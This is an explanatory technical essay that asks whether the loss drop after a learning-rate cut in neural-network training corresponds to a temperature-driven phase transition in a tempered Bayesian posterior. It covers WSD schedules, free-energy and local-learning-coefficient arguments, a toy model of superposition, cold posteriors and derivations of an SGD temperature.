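# Learning-rate decay as cooling: does the loss drop match a temperature transition in a Bayesian posterior?

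## Learning-rate schedules, tempered posteriors and phase transitions

Learning-rate decay means shortening the steps of a neural network's training algorithm as training goes on. Nearly every large training run uses it, and when engineers shorten the steps abruptly, the network's error often drops abruptly too. A common explanation compares this to cooling a hot material until it settles, because training steps are noisy and longer steps add more noise. Bayesian statistics also has a form of cooling, applied to a probability distribution over all possible settings of the network. As the distribution cools, it can jump from one kind of solution to another. This jump resembles the drop in error during training, but the two may not be the same event.

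### Training by noisy steps

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which the letter w denotes together. The training loss L_n(w) is the network's average error over n training examples. Gradient descent computes the gradient, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way against it. With billions of examples an exact gradient costs too much to compute at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore draws a random batch of B examples, averages their gradients into an estimate g, and makes the update

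w ← w − ηg

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The estimate g is right on average. Its error on any one batch is the gradient noise. A larger batch averages more of this noise away, and a smaller η passes less of it on to the weights. For small steps the two effects combine, as Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, explain in their review: the noise acts like a temperature proportional to η/B. If every direction in weight space had the same per-example gradient variance c, the SGD temperature would be ηc/(2B). Real gradient noise is anisotropic, meaning that its variance differs between directions, often by a great deal.

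Practical training runs rarely use the plain SGD update. Momentum replaces g with a running sum of recent gradients in which older ones count for less. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a small fraction at each step. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradients, and AdamW adds weight decay to Adam as a separate operation. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) reports that open frontier models with published recipes have switched to Muon for most of their weight matrices since 2025. Muon makes a matrix's update equally strong in all the directions in which it acts. The temperature formula is for plain SGD and may not apply unchanged to these methods.

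### Schedules and the drop in loss

A schedule sets the learning rate η at each step. Most schedules begin with a warmup, in which η rises from near zero to its peak, and differ after that. The warmup lets the network train stably at a higher peak η.

Step decay holds η constant and cuts it at chosen moments. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small language model for European languages, records one such cut: after 40,000 steps at 0.0025 improvement had slowed, and the team lowered η to 0.0005. Cosine decay lowers η along a smooth curve,

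η_t = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/S))

where t counts the steps since warmup and S is their planned total. The planner has to choose S in advance, and a run that continues past S does worse than one planned for the greater length from the start. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, introduced the warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD) to escape this constraint. It keeps η at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final cooldown, so that an engineer can stop at any point of the stable stage and cool from there. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the cooldown at the last 10–20% of steps and describes WSD as the emerging standard for pretraining.

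Runs also differ in how far they lower the learning rate. In a table that Apte compiled, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all finish at a tenth of their peak rate. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, lowered Index-1.9B's rate to a hundredth of its peak, and the MiniLingua run ended at zero. If temperature were proportional to the learning rate η, it would fall tenfold in the first three runs, a hundredfold in Index-1.9B and to zero in MiniLingua.

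WSD makes the effect of lowering η easy to see because η stays constant throughout the stable stage. The loss stays high during that stage, then falls steeply in the cooldown. In a 36-million-parameter model trained by Hu and colleagues, it fell to the level of a cosine run of the same length, or below it. A cooldown of 10% of the training tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) was enough for the full benefit, while 2.5% was too short. In a 2.4-billion-parameter model, they also found that the largest weight change per step shrank along with η, so the loss fell fastest when the weights were moving least.

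Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, started from one trained network of 210 million parameters and lowered η to zero along several curves. Validation perplexity (the exponential of the loss on held-out text) closely followed each curve, though the final values differed. Noise that shrinks as η falls would produce this pattern, and a long series of small transitions might, but a single transition at one critical temperature would not. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, favour the shrinking-noise explanation. They picture a training run that bounces between the steep sides of a valley until the cooldown lets it sink to the river at the bottom.

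The steep drop in loss makes the learning-rate cut look more effective than it is. Li and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on a trillion tokens under cosine, linear and WSD schedules, and the three final validation losses were essentially the same. Much of the WSD drop is therefore a reduction that happens gradually under the other schedules.

Changes in training data also make the loss drop harder to interpret. Developers often save their best text for the cooldown. Li and colleagues did so with Index-1.9B, and the MiniLingua team raised the share of high-quality data to 30%. *MiniLingua* attributes its sharp drop in loss to the better data. When the data changes during the cooldown, a drop in a production run is weak evidence about temperature. Sudden improvement can also occur without a learning-rate cut. Between 1.0 and 1.2 trillion tokens, with η constant and the data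 mixture unchanged, Index-1.9B rose from about 26 to 33 on the knowledge test MMLU and from about 27 to 36 on its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. Li and colleagues have no explanation for this. Although these are test scores rather than losses, they are a reason not to attribute every abrupt gain to the schedule.

### Posteriors, temperature and free energy

SGD produces one setting of the weights, whereas Bayesian statistics assigns a probability to every setting w. The prior φ(w) expresses how plausible each w is before any data arrive. The likelihood of w is the probability that a network with those weights gives to the observed outputs. If the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of that probability, a convention that covers the usual losses in machine learning, the likelihood of n examples is exp(−nL_n(w)), where L_n(w) is their average loss. The posterior is the prior times the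 likelihood, rescaled so that the total is one.

The tempered posterior has one more dial, the inverse temperature β:

p(w) ∝ φ(w) exp(−nβL_n(w))

At β = 1, the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior. The posterior temperature is 1/β, so cooling means raising β, which concentrates the probability around the weights with the lowest training loss. As β approaches zero, the data lose their influence and the tempered posterior approaches the prior.

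With a flat prior, the tempered posterior is the same as the Gibbs distribution from physics, exp(−L/T), with T = 1/(nβ). The Gibbs distribution describes a system with energy L in equilibrium with surroundings at temperature T, which here equals the posterior temperature divided by the number of examples. If SGD at a fixed learning rate would eventually visit each region of weight space with a steady frequency, those frequencies form its stationary distribution. According to Huang and Deng, this distribution takes the Gibbs form when the noise is equally strong in all directions and at all points, and they treat this condition as necessary. SGD noise varies with both direction and position, which is a difficulty for the cooling analogy.

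How much probability does a whole region of weight space hold? Two things decide it. Low loss raises the probability of each point, and large volume supplies more points. The free energy of a region combines them in one number,

F = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−L(w)/T) dw

with the integral running over the region. Low free energy means high probability. A region can reach it by fitting the data well or by being roomy, and the temperature sets the exchange rate. When T is high, differences in loss hardly count and room wins. When T is low, loss wins.

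The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast the volume of low-loss weights around a minimum shrinks as the allowed excess loss, ε, shrinks. Take a network with a single weight w. If its loss is L = w², the loss stays below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2), which is an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If L = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). The exponent of ε is λ, so λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. When ε = 0.0001, the intervals have lengths 0.02 and 0.2, so the interval for w⁴ is ten times as long, and this ratio grows as ε shrinks.

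*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines λ in the same way for any number of weights. Around a minimum, the volume of weights with excess loss below ε shrinks like ε^λ, up to a possible logarithmic factor. The paper also interprets λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the allowed error is halved. In this sense, a solution with low λ is simpler than one with high λ. A minimum that curves upward in all d directions has λ = d/2. The value of λ is smaller when some directions barely affect the loss or do not affect it at all, as is usual in neural networks. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ has two weights, but its λ at the origin is 1/4.

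The two bowls also show the effect of temperature alone. Under the Gibbs distribution, the weight fluctuates around zero, which adds an average excess loss, the thermal loss. The integral of exp(−L/T) is proportional to T^(1/2) for w² and to T^(1/4) for w⁴, so the thermal loss is exactly λT, or T/2 and T/4 respectively. As either system cools, its thermal loss falls smoothly in proportion to T, while the minimum stays in place. Lau and colleagues use this relation to estimate λ in real networks. They sample weights near a trained solution from a tempered posterior with β = 1/log n, subtract the solution's loss from the average sampled loss, and multiply the difference by nβ.

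### Phases and the two meanings of "transition"

A phase is a region of weight space around one kind of solution, with its own loss and its own λ. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a small network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the six from them. The network represents each input by an arrow in the plane, and in the good solutions the tips of the arrows form regular polygons. Two of its phases are the regions around the pentagon and hexagon solutions. The pentagon leaves out one input and has a loss of 0.0687 and λ = 7. The hexagon represents all six, with a lower loss of 0.0482 and a higher λ of 8.5.

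In a first-order transition, which of two phases dominates changes. When water boils, for example, liquid and vapour are both possible states on either side of the boiling point, but the one with the lower free energy changes there. The same exchange can occur between two bowls that are far apart, a flat one, w⁴, with its floor raised to a loss of 0.001, and a sharper one, w², with its floor at zero. At T = 0.01, the flat bowl holds about three quarters of the probability despite its higher floor. Lowering T to 0.0001, without moving or reshaping either bowl, reduces its share to less than a tenth of a percent. With finitely many weights, this exchange is strictly a steep crossover, and it becomes a true jump only in an idealized limit.

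In a second-order transition, one phase changes continuously into another. When an iron magnet is heated, for example, its magnetization falls continuously to zero at a critical temperature. A loss function can also change continuously. For positive a, the loss (w² − a)² has two minima, at plus and minus the square root of a, each with λ = 1/2. As a shrinks to zero, they merge into the single minimum of w⁴, where λ = 1/4. This change comes from the shape of the loss, not the temperature. The average loss jumps at an ideal first-order transition but stays continuous at a second-order one, where at most its slope changes. If a posterior transition does explain a sudden fall in training loss, a first-order one is therefore the natural candidate.

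Chen and colleagues use the term "Bayesian transition" only for a change in which phase the posterior favours. In their experiments, increasing the number of examples n from 600 to 700 moved most of the posterior's probability from the pentagon to the hexagon. Changing β can also move the probability, because β multiplies n in the exponent. Each value of n or β gives a separate distribution, and the transition is a difference between neighbouring distributions, so no weights move.

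In a dynamical transition, a single training run stays for a while near one critical point of the loss, where the gradient vanishes, and later moves close to another. The loss curve often shows a plateau, a drop and a new plateau. Chen and colleagues trained the same toy network by SGD on 1,000 examples, with batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005, starting close to a four-cornered arrangement. The runs plateaued at the losses of known critical points, and some changed from a square to a pentagon. The estimated λ generally rose as the loss fell.

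A Bayesian transition can occur without a matching dynamical transition in training. Chen and colleagues found that the posterior moved from pentagon to hexagon, but they never saw a training run do so. A run may never get from one phase to another if the two are far apart or separated by high losses. They also propose that whenever a training run makes a dynamical transition, a Bayesian transition between the same two phases exists at some sample size n, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they observed and leaves two undecided. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it comes from one very small network. The hypothesis also concerns sample size and does not cover what a cut in the learning rate should do.

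Suppose an engineer trains a model at a constant learning rate η, then lowers η, and the loss drops. The run could have stayed in the same phase and shed only thermal loss. In that case the weights would stay near the same solution, λ would not change, and the excess loss would shrink as the temperature falls. Alternatively, the lower temperature could have changed the phase, so that the run is now near a different solution with lower loss and higher λ, and the tempered posterior moves to that same solution at the matching β. The drop may also have no counterpart in the posterior, if the smaller steps took the run somewhere that no value of β would have put it.

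## Lowering the temperature compared with adding data

Chen and colleagues found their Bayesian transition by adding examples. Cutting the learning rate adds no examples, so its counterpart in the posterior, if it has one, is a rise in β with n fixed. In the simplest theory, raising β has the same effect as adding examples. The theory also predicts how far the loss should fall at a transition and how far it should fall from cooling alone.

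### The free energy of a phase

Consider a phase whose best solution has loss L and local learning coefficient λ. A nearby setting of the weights with excess loss ε has a probability density lower by the factor exp(−nβε). Settings with ε far above 1/(nβ) therefore hardly count, while those with ε below it count almost fully. By the definition of λ, the volume of the settings that count is proportional to (nβ)^(−λ). Multiplying this volume by exp(−nβL), the factor for the best solution itself, gives the phase's weight in the posterior up to a constant. Minus the logarithm of that weight is the free energy:

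F ≈ nβL + λ log(nβ) + c

The constant c depends on the prior density near the solution and on the detailed shape of the minimum. Chen and colleagues use this formula at β = 1, where nβ equals n.

The penalty for a phase's loss grows in proportion to nβ, while the penalty for its λ grows only in proportion to log(nβ). Once nβ is large enough, a complex phase with a low loss therefore has more posterior mass than a simple phase with a high loss. If two phases have the same loss, only their λ terms differ, and the simpler phase gains posterior mass relative to the other as nβ grows. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes this second case for solutions that all fit the truth exactly, where those with the smallest λ take up a larger share of the posterior as n increases.

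Since n and β appear in the formula only as a product, doubling β should move the posterior between phases just as doubling n does. But the formula is an approximation for large nβ, and it treats L as a fixed number, although the training loss depends on which examples are in the dataset.

### The pentagon and the hexagon

The toy model of superposition provides numbers for the formula. Going from the pentagon to the hexagon lowers the loss by 0.02055 and raises λ by 1.5. The increase in λ comes from the sixth input, which the pentagon leaves out. In the pentagon, that input's arrow (two weights) and bias (a constant that the network adds to the output) can vary without affecting the loss. The hexagon fixes all three, and each adds ½ to λ.

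The constant changes by +2.7535. Chen and colleagues estimate it from the prior alone, a standard normal distribution that penalizes half the squared distance from the origin. The hexagon lies further out, so it pays more. The two phases have equal free energy when

−0.02055 nβ + 1.5 log(nβ) + 2.7535 = 0

which gives nβ ≈ 601. At β = 1 the swap comes at 601 examples. With 1,000 examples it comes at β ≈ 0.6, and with only 100 examples the posterior would have to cool to β ≈ 6. Ignoring the change in the constant would put the swap at about 445, so the prior has a noticeable effect even though it does not grow with n.

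To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior over a range of n, with β fixed at 1. For each n they generated ten datasets and ran six Markov chains on each. These chains are random walks designed to visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. They sorted the samples by the number of corners in the outline of the six arrows and by the number of positive biases. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between n = 600 and n = 700. The same approach also gave the right answer in smaller versions of the model. With five inputs, the posterior moved from a square to a pentagon. With four inputs, it stayed with the square, which already has zero loss.

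The close agreement at 600 may be partly luck. The paper's likelihood has a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, but the loss in the free-energy calculation omits it. If the sampler used the likelihood as written, the formula should have used half the loss difference, which would move the predicted swap to about 1,300. The estimate of the constant also ignores how sharply each minimum curves. The sampling establishes that the swap happens in the predicted direction, but it is weaker evidence for the swap's exact position.

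The swap is also more gradual than the word "transition" suggests. If only these two phases compete, the hexagon's share of the posterior is 1/(1 + exp(ΔF)), where ΔF is its free energy minus the pentagon's. This share rises from 10% at nβ ≈ 480 to 90% at nβ ≈ 720, a 1.5-fold increase in nβ. With 1,000 examples, β would go from 0.48 to 0.72. A tenfold cut in temperature could easily cover this whole range, while a cut of a few percent would barely change the hexagon's share.

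### How much of a drop comes from cooling alone

Differentiating the free energy with respect to nβ gives the average training loss in a phase:

average loss ≈ L + λ/(nβ)

The second term is the thermal loss λT of the two bowls, with T = 1/(nβ).

At the swap, nβ = 601, the average loss is 0.0804 in the pentagon phase and 0.0623 in the hexagon phase, so moving from pentagon to hexagon lowers the loss by about 0.018. This is slightly less than the difference in loss between the two minima, because the hexagon has the larger thermal loss. If the posterior is already in the hexagon phase at nβ = 601 and its temperature then falls tenfold, its thermal loss falls from 0.0141 to 0.0014. That is a drop of about 0.013 with no change of phase, so the size of a drop alone does not show whether the phase changed.

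Cooling the posterior lowers the average training loss whether or not a transition occurs. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, derives a general rule for how averages change with β. Applied to the loss, the rule implies that the average of nL_n falls as β rises, at a rate equal to the variance of nL_n. Since a variance is never negative, cooling cannot raise the average loss.

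The same rule suggests a better test for a transition than the size of the drop. One can measure the loss at many closely spaced temperatures and look for a steep stretch or a peak in its fluctuations. Within one phase, the variance of nβL_n is about λ, which is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon. At the swap, half the samples come from each phase, and their values of nβL_n differ by nearly 11 on average, which adds about 29 to the variance and brings it to about 37. The average loss also falls faster there. It drops by about 0.020 between nβ = 480 and 720, whereas it would fall by only 0.005 or 0.006 if the phase did not change.

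In large networks even the smooth part of the curve may not follow λ/(nβ) exactly. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, show why with a loss that is quadratic in every direction and a Gaussian prior of width r around the trained weights. If a direction has curvature μ, its contribution to λ, as estimated at inverse temperature τ (their symbol for nβ), is

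½ · τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ)

A steep direction contributes ½ to the estimated λ, as the theory predicts. A nearly flat direction contributes almost nothing until τ is large, because the prior, rather than the loss, confines it. As the system cools, more directions contribute and the estimated λ rises, so the excess loss falls more slowly than 1/(nβ).

Estimates of λ from several temperatures have the same problem. If λ were constant, the average loss plotted against 1/β would be a straight line with slope λ/n. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) fits a curve instead, to allow for an effective λ that changes with temperature in finite samples. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns that if nβ is too small, the sampler may cross into a neighbouring basin, in which case the estimate no longer describes the original solution.

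Ji and colleagues had a related problem with Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. With the usual settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they kept the sampler close enough to the trained weights to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected little besides the prior. A published λ for a large model is therefore unreliable for predicting how far its loss should fall on cooling.

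### Where cooling and adding data part

Setting β = 2 has exactly the same effect on the posterior as duplicating every example in the dataset, which doubles n and leaves the average loss L_n unchanged. The duplicates concentrate the posterior. Cooling differs from adding data only because new examples provide information that duplicates don't.

Let the true loss L(w) be the average loss over the distribution from which the n training examples were drawn. Raising β at fixed n concentrates the posterior around the minimum of the training loss, which depends partly on accidents of the sample. Raising n at β = 1 also concentrates the posterior, but around the minimum of the true loss, because the training loss approaches the true loss as n grows.

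Estimating a single mean shows the difference in numbers. Suppose each observation is an unknown mean plus normal noise of variance 1, the prior is flat, and the loss is half the squared error. The tempered posterior is then a normal distribution centred on the sample mean, with variance 1/(nβ). On average, a random draw from it has a training loss 1/(2nβ) above its minimum and a true loss 1/(2nβ) + 1/(2n) above its minimum. The true loss has the extra 1/(2n) because the sample mean differs from the true mean.

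| Examples n | β | nβ | Excess training loss | Excess true loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0055 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |

Lowering the temperature tenfold reduces the excess training loss by the same amount as using ten times as much data. However, the lower temperature reduces the excess true loss by less than half, while the additional data reduces it by nine tenths.

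In this example, the gap between the true and the training loss is 1/n at every temperature. *Dead Directions* (2026) derives the same gap for any minimum shaped like w². For a minimum shaped like w⁴, cooling widens the gap slightly, from about 0.31/n at β = ½ to 0.39/n at β = 2.

Cooling also changes how much the transition depends on the particular dataset. Across datasets of n examples, the difference in training loss between two phases varies around its true value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The free energy multiplies this difference by nβ, so the random part of the free energy difference is proportional to β√n, which equals √β · √(nβ). At equal nβ, the fluctuations are therefore √β times as large as at β = 1. *Dead Directions* has the same scaling in its limit, where the sampling noise is a normal variable whose variance is proportional to β. For the swap at nβ = 601, a dataset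 of 1,000 examples at β = 0.6 has fluctuations 0.77 times as large as one of 601 examples at β = 1. With 100 examples at β = 6, they are 2.5 times as large. Strong cooling with a small dataset can therefore give a different swap point for each sample, or favour a phase that would not be favoured on new data.

As an extreme case, Dmitry points out in a LessWrong post on tempered posteriors that a network can always lower its average loss by about 1/n by memorizing a single example. Memorization is then more favorable than any real pattern that lowers the loss by less for the same complexity. The free energy multiplies the loss by nβ, so the reduction of 1/n becomes β. Cooling therefore makes memorization more favorable, while adding data does not. For example, if a network with n = 1,000 can reduce one example's loss by 1 by fixing one more weight, which adds ½ to λ, doing so lowers the free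 energy when β exceeds ½ log(1,000β), or from β ≈ 4.2 upwards if the constants are equal. With 4,200 examples at β = 1, nβ is the same, but memorizing the example lowers the loss term by only 1 and still raises the complexity term by about 4.2, so the posterior doesn't favor it. Cooling far beyond β = 1 can thus produce transitions that no amount of new data would.

Raising β is therefore most reliably equivalent to raising n when β is not much above 1 and the competing phases differ by a true pattern that many examples support, as the pentagon and hexagon do.

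### Experiments that vary the temperature

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that includes both data and temperature for a transition in a small attention network. The network is a single attention layer trained to output the previous token at each position of a random sequence. It can spread its attention evenly over the sequence or concentrate it on the previous token. With softmax attention, which standard language models use, the posterior jumps from even attention to copying at about 300 training sequences, and the loss drops discontinuously, making this a first-order transition. Networks trained with Adam jumped at the same point, as did networks sampled with Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to gradient steps so that they sample the posterior.

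The likelihood in this model divides the squared error by a noise variance σ², so 1/σ² acts as β. In Lavie and colleagues' formula, the critical number of sequences is proportional to σ², so halving the temperature should halve the data needed, as the product nβ implies. But their derivation replaces the loss on the actual sequences with the loss on the whole population, which removes the sampling fluctuations that could make cooling and adding data differ. They compared the predicted boundary with networks trained on different numbers of sequences, sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes, so the predicted effect of temperature is supported only by the formula.

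The posterior can change structure without a jump. When Lavie and colleagues replaced softmax attention with linear attention, the network learned the same task in a second-order transition followed by a gradual shift towards copying, and the loss changed continuously.

In experiments he describes as illustrative, Plummer varied the inverse temperature β directly in three models: a mixture of normal distributions, a regression whose coefficient matrix has limited rank, and a network of ten hidden units that learns to imitate another network. He sampled each posterior at values of β spanning several orders of magnitude. For the network, he tracked the effective number of active units, which is ten if all units contribute equally and one if only one contributes. This number fell smoothly as β rose, and its fluctuations peaked at an intermediate β. The mixture and the regression behaved similarly.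 A gradual crossover would produce a peak without a jump, but a second-order transition in a small system would look much the same.

In these models cooling made the solution simpler, whereas in the toy model of superposition it favours the more complex hexagon. Both results are consistent with the free energy. Several arrangements of the ten units can imitate the target network about equally well, and among solutions of equal loss, the one with the lowest λ gains posterior probability on cooling. Also, the number of active units does not measure λ. At the hottest temperatures the posterior is close to the prior, and many units are active simply because their weights are random.

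A companion paper, *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2026), used a narrower range of β, with seven values from 0.25 to 2, and 200 examples. The models were again a two-part mixture and a low-rank regression. As β rose, the fluctuations in the loss of individual examples shrank smoothly, and the share of examples assigned to each part of the mixture settled without a jump. The mixture had the same number of parts as the model that generated its data, and the regression had the same rank as the one that generated its data. The posterior may have had no competing phase to jump to, so the smooth curves are weak evidence about models that do have one.

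The broadest search for a jump in neural networks also found none. *Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (Yallup, 2026) examined networks with two hidden layers of 16 units and 528 to 1,280 weights on five standard classification datasets. In a first-order transition, the distribution of total loss across posterior samples has two peaks with a valley between them, and the valley deepens as the system grows. None of the five networks showed this. The method blurs differences smaller than a few units of nL_n, but the pentagon and hexagon differ by about 11, so it should have resolved a swap of that size near β = 1. A swap at a very different temperature might leave only a shoulder on the main peak and be easier to miss.

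Yallup also shows that gradual cooling can miss a known transition. One test distribution had a broad region with 10% of the probability and a narrow spike with the other 90%. He spread 1,000 samples over the prior and cooled them step by step to β = 1. None reached the spike, so the method underestimated the total probability by a factor of ten. In a physical model with 1,600 sites and two equally likely phases, cooled samples all stayed in one phase, even when the cooling took 10,000 steps. His own method, which lowers a ceiling on the loss instead of the temperature, found both phases. Because the neural-network scan used a method that can cross such gaps, the absence of two peaks is some evidence against a transition there. A smooth curve from ordinary tempering is weaker evidence, because the sampler may have stayed in the old phase after most of the posterior probability had shifted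 to the new one.

Analytically solvable models avoid the sampling problem. *Replica Theory of Spherical Boltzmann Machine Ensembles* (2026) analyses a simple generative model and finds a cascade of posterior transitions whose positions depend on the structure of the data. Some posteriors therefore do have such transitions, but these experiments have not yet found one for neural networks on ordinary data as β rises at fixed n.

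### Cold posteriors

A separate line of research cools posteriors to improve predictions. Bayesian neural networks sometimes predict better at a posterior temperature below 1, a finding called the *cold posterior effect*. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports this effect in networks that learn to play simplified Atari games. In 50 runs at each of five temperatures, colder posteriors clearly scored higher.

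Cooling can improve predictions without causing a phase change. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) studies a common approximation to the posterior that treats the weights as independent. This approximation can make predictions too spread out. In the paper's Gaussian examples, the right amount of cooling corrects this error and restores the exact predictions, and the posterior has only one peak throughout.

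Lowering the temperature does not always help. In the solvable model of *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026), the best posterior temperature can be above 1, below 1 or zero, depending on the problem's parameters. *Replica Theory of Spherical Boltzmann Machine Ensembles* finds that the best temperature increases as the test data become less like the training data.

These studies mostly judge a prediction averaged over many posterior samples, whereas a training run ends with a single setting of the weights. This difference can determine whether cooling helps. In the example of the unknown mean, a single draw has an excess true loss of 1/(2n) + 1/(2nβ), which cooling reduces. The averaged prediction has an excess of about 1/(2n) at any moderate β, so cooling barely improves it. *Priors Matter* cites a more general proof that, under several conditions including a large sample, tempering does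 not affect predictive performance. A learning-rate cut could therefore lower a single network's loss by removing thermal loss, even where averaging over a cold posterior would predict no better than averaging over an ordinary one.

Many cold-posterior studies raise the prior as well as the likelihood to the power β. As β increases, the distribution then concentrates around the minimum of the training loss plus a penalty from the prior. In the toy model with 1,000 examples, raising the prior to the power β would multiply its contribution of 2.7535 by β, moving the swap from β ≈ 0.60 to β ≈ 0.53. With a Gaussian prior, the penalty is proportional to the squared size of the weights, as in the usual form of weight decay, so this distribution may be the closer comparison for a network trained with weight decay.

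## The case that learning-rate decay cools a posterior

The cooling view needs a formula for β in terms of the learning rate η and the batch size B, because someone training with SGD chooses only η and B, not β directly as in sampling a tempered posterior. The formula takes a few lines to derive if the gradient noise is equally strong in all directions.

### From SGD steps to a temperature

Each SGD step moves the weights by −η∇L, where η is the learning rate and L is the loss, plus a random kick from gradient noise. If the gradient of a single example has variance c in every direction, averaging over B examples reduces the variance to c/B. Multiplying the gradient by η then gives the kick a variance of η²c/B in each direction.

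Now let a clock t advance by η at every step. One unit of t takes 1/η steps. Over that time the slope moves the weights by about −∇L, while the variances of the independent kicks add up to (1/η) · η²c/B = ηc/B. For small steps, SGD therefore behaves like the continuous process

dw = −∇L dt + √(ηc/B) dW

where dW is random motion with variance 1 per unit of time. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, pointed out that η and B enter this equation only through their ratio. Physicists write the same equation with √(2T) in front of dW, where T is the temperature, so the SGD temperature is T = ηc/(2B).

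To find the stationary distribution, imagine a large population of runs with density p(w). The slope carries runs downhill, which produces a flow of −p∇L. Random motion carries them from crowded regions to emptier ones, which produces a flow of −T∇p. The density stops changing when the two flows cancel everywhere, so that ∇log p = −∇L/T. The solution is

p(w) ∝ exp(−L/T) = exp(−2BL/(ηc))

(Jastrzębski and colleagues print an exponent a quarter of this size, which does not follow from their own equation.) A tempered posterior with a flat prior has the same form, with T = 1/(nβ), so the two match when

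nβ = 2B/(ηc)

Cutting η tenfold therefore multiplies nβ by ten. For example, with c = 1 and B = 100, lowering η from 0.1 to 0.01 raises nβ from 2,000 to 20,000.

The continuous equation is accurate only while the learning rate η is small compared with 1/μ, where μ is the curvature of the loss. For the quadratic loss ½μw², the equation gives a variance of T/μ, but SGD settles at T/μ divided by (1 − ημ/2). The true variance is about 5% above the predicted value at ημ = 0.1 and twice the predicted value at ημ = 1. At ημ = 2, the run diverges.

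### Why the dataset size drops out

The number of examples n does not appear in 2B/(ηc). Gradient noise depends on how much the examples in a batch differ from one another, so doubling the dataset at fixed η and B does not change the SGD temperature. The product nβ also stays the same, so β halves.

This is consistent with the well-known noise scale of about ηn/B in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017), even though that scale grows with the dataset. The paper sums the loss over all n examples instead of averaging it. This makes both the energies and the corresponding temperature n times as large, so the factors of n cancel in exp(−energy/temperature). The noise scale therefore measures the posterior temperature 1/β, while η/B measures 1/(nβ).

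Smith and Le also have some evidence that the posterior temperature matters. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 800 units to recognize handwritten digits and looked for the batch size B that gave the best test accuracy. The best B grew in proportion to η over two orders of magnitude, and in proportion to n once the dataset had more than about 20,000 images. Both results are what we would expect if accuracy peaks at a fixed posterior temperature, because B should then grow in proportion to ηn. But accuracy is only indirect evidence of which distribution SGD samples, and the advantage of small batches shrank considerably when they added a penalty on large weights.

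### Constant-rate SGD as an approximate sampler

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, reached the same temperature without assuming equal noise. They made four other assumptions:

- The gradient noise follows a normal distribution.
- Its covariance C is the same throughout the region that the run visits.
- The steps are small enough for the continuous equation to hold.
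- The loss in that region is a bowl that curves upward in every direction.

Under these assumptions, SGD at a constant rate settles into a normal distribution centred on the minimum. Its covariance Σ satisfies

HΣ + ΣH = (η/B) C

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures at the minimum. Mandt and colleagues then looked for the constant η that brings this distribution closest to the ordinary posterior. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The best value is η = 2B/(nc), with c now the average of the noise variance over all directions. This is the equal-noise rule at β = 1, so the rule still gives the best single temperature when the noise differs between directions.

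The equation for Σ has another consequence that favours the cooling view. Summing the diagonal entries of both sides shows that SGD's average excess loss is (d/2)T for a network with d weights, whatever the shapes of H and C. A posterior at temperature T in the same bowl has λ = d/2, so its thermal loss is the same. SGD can therefore match the posterior's average loss even when the distribution of its weights has a different shape.

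The shape was often badly wrong in tests by Mandt and colleagues. They fitted linear regressions to data on wine quality and protein structure, and a logistic regression to data on skin colour. They compared SGD at the best single learning rate with a version that rescales the steps by the inverse of the full noise covariance, which according to the theory samples from the exact posterior.

| Dataset | Examples | KL divergence, best single rate | KL divergence, full rescaling |
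|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 4,898 | 18.7 | 0.7 |
| Skin | 245,057 | 0.471 | 0.005 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 1,000.9 | 1.8 |

These models have at most 11 input features. In so few dimensions, a divergence of 1,000 means that SGD was exploring weights to which the posterior gives almost no probability. This happens because real noise is unequal across directions. Full rescaling fixes this, but it needs a matrix with d² entries, which is impractical for a large network.

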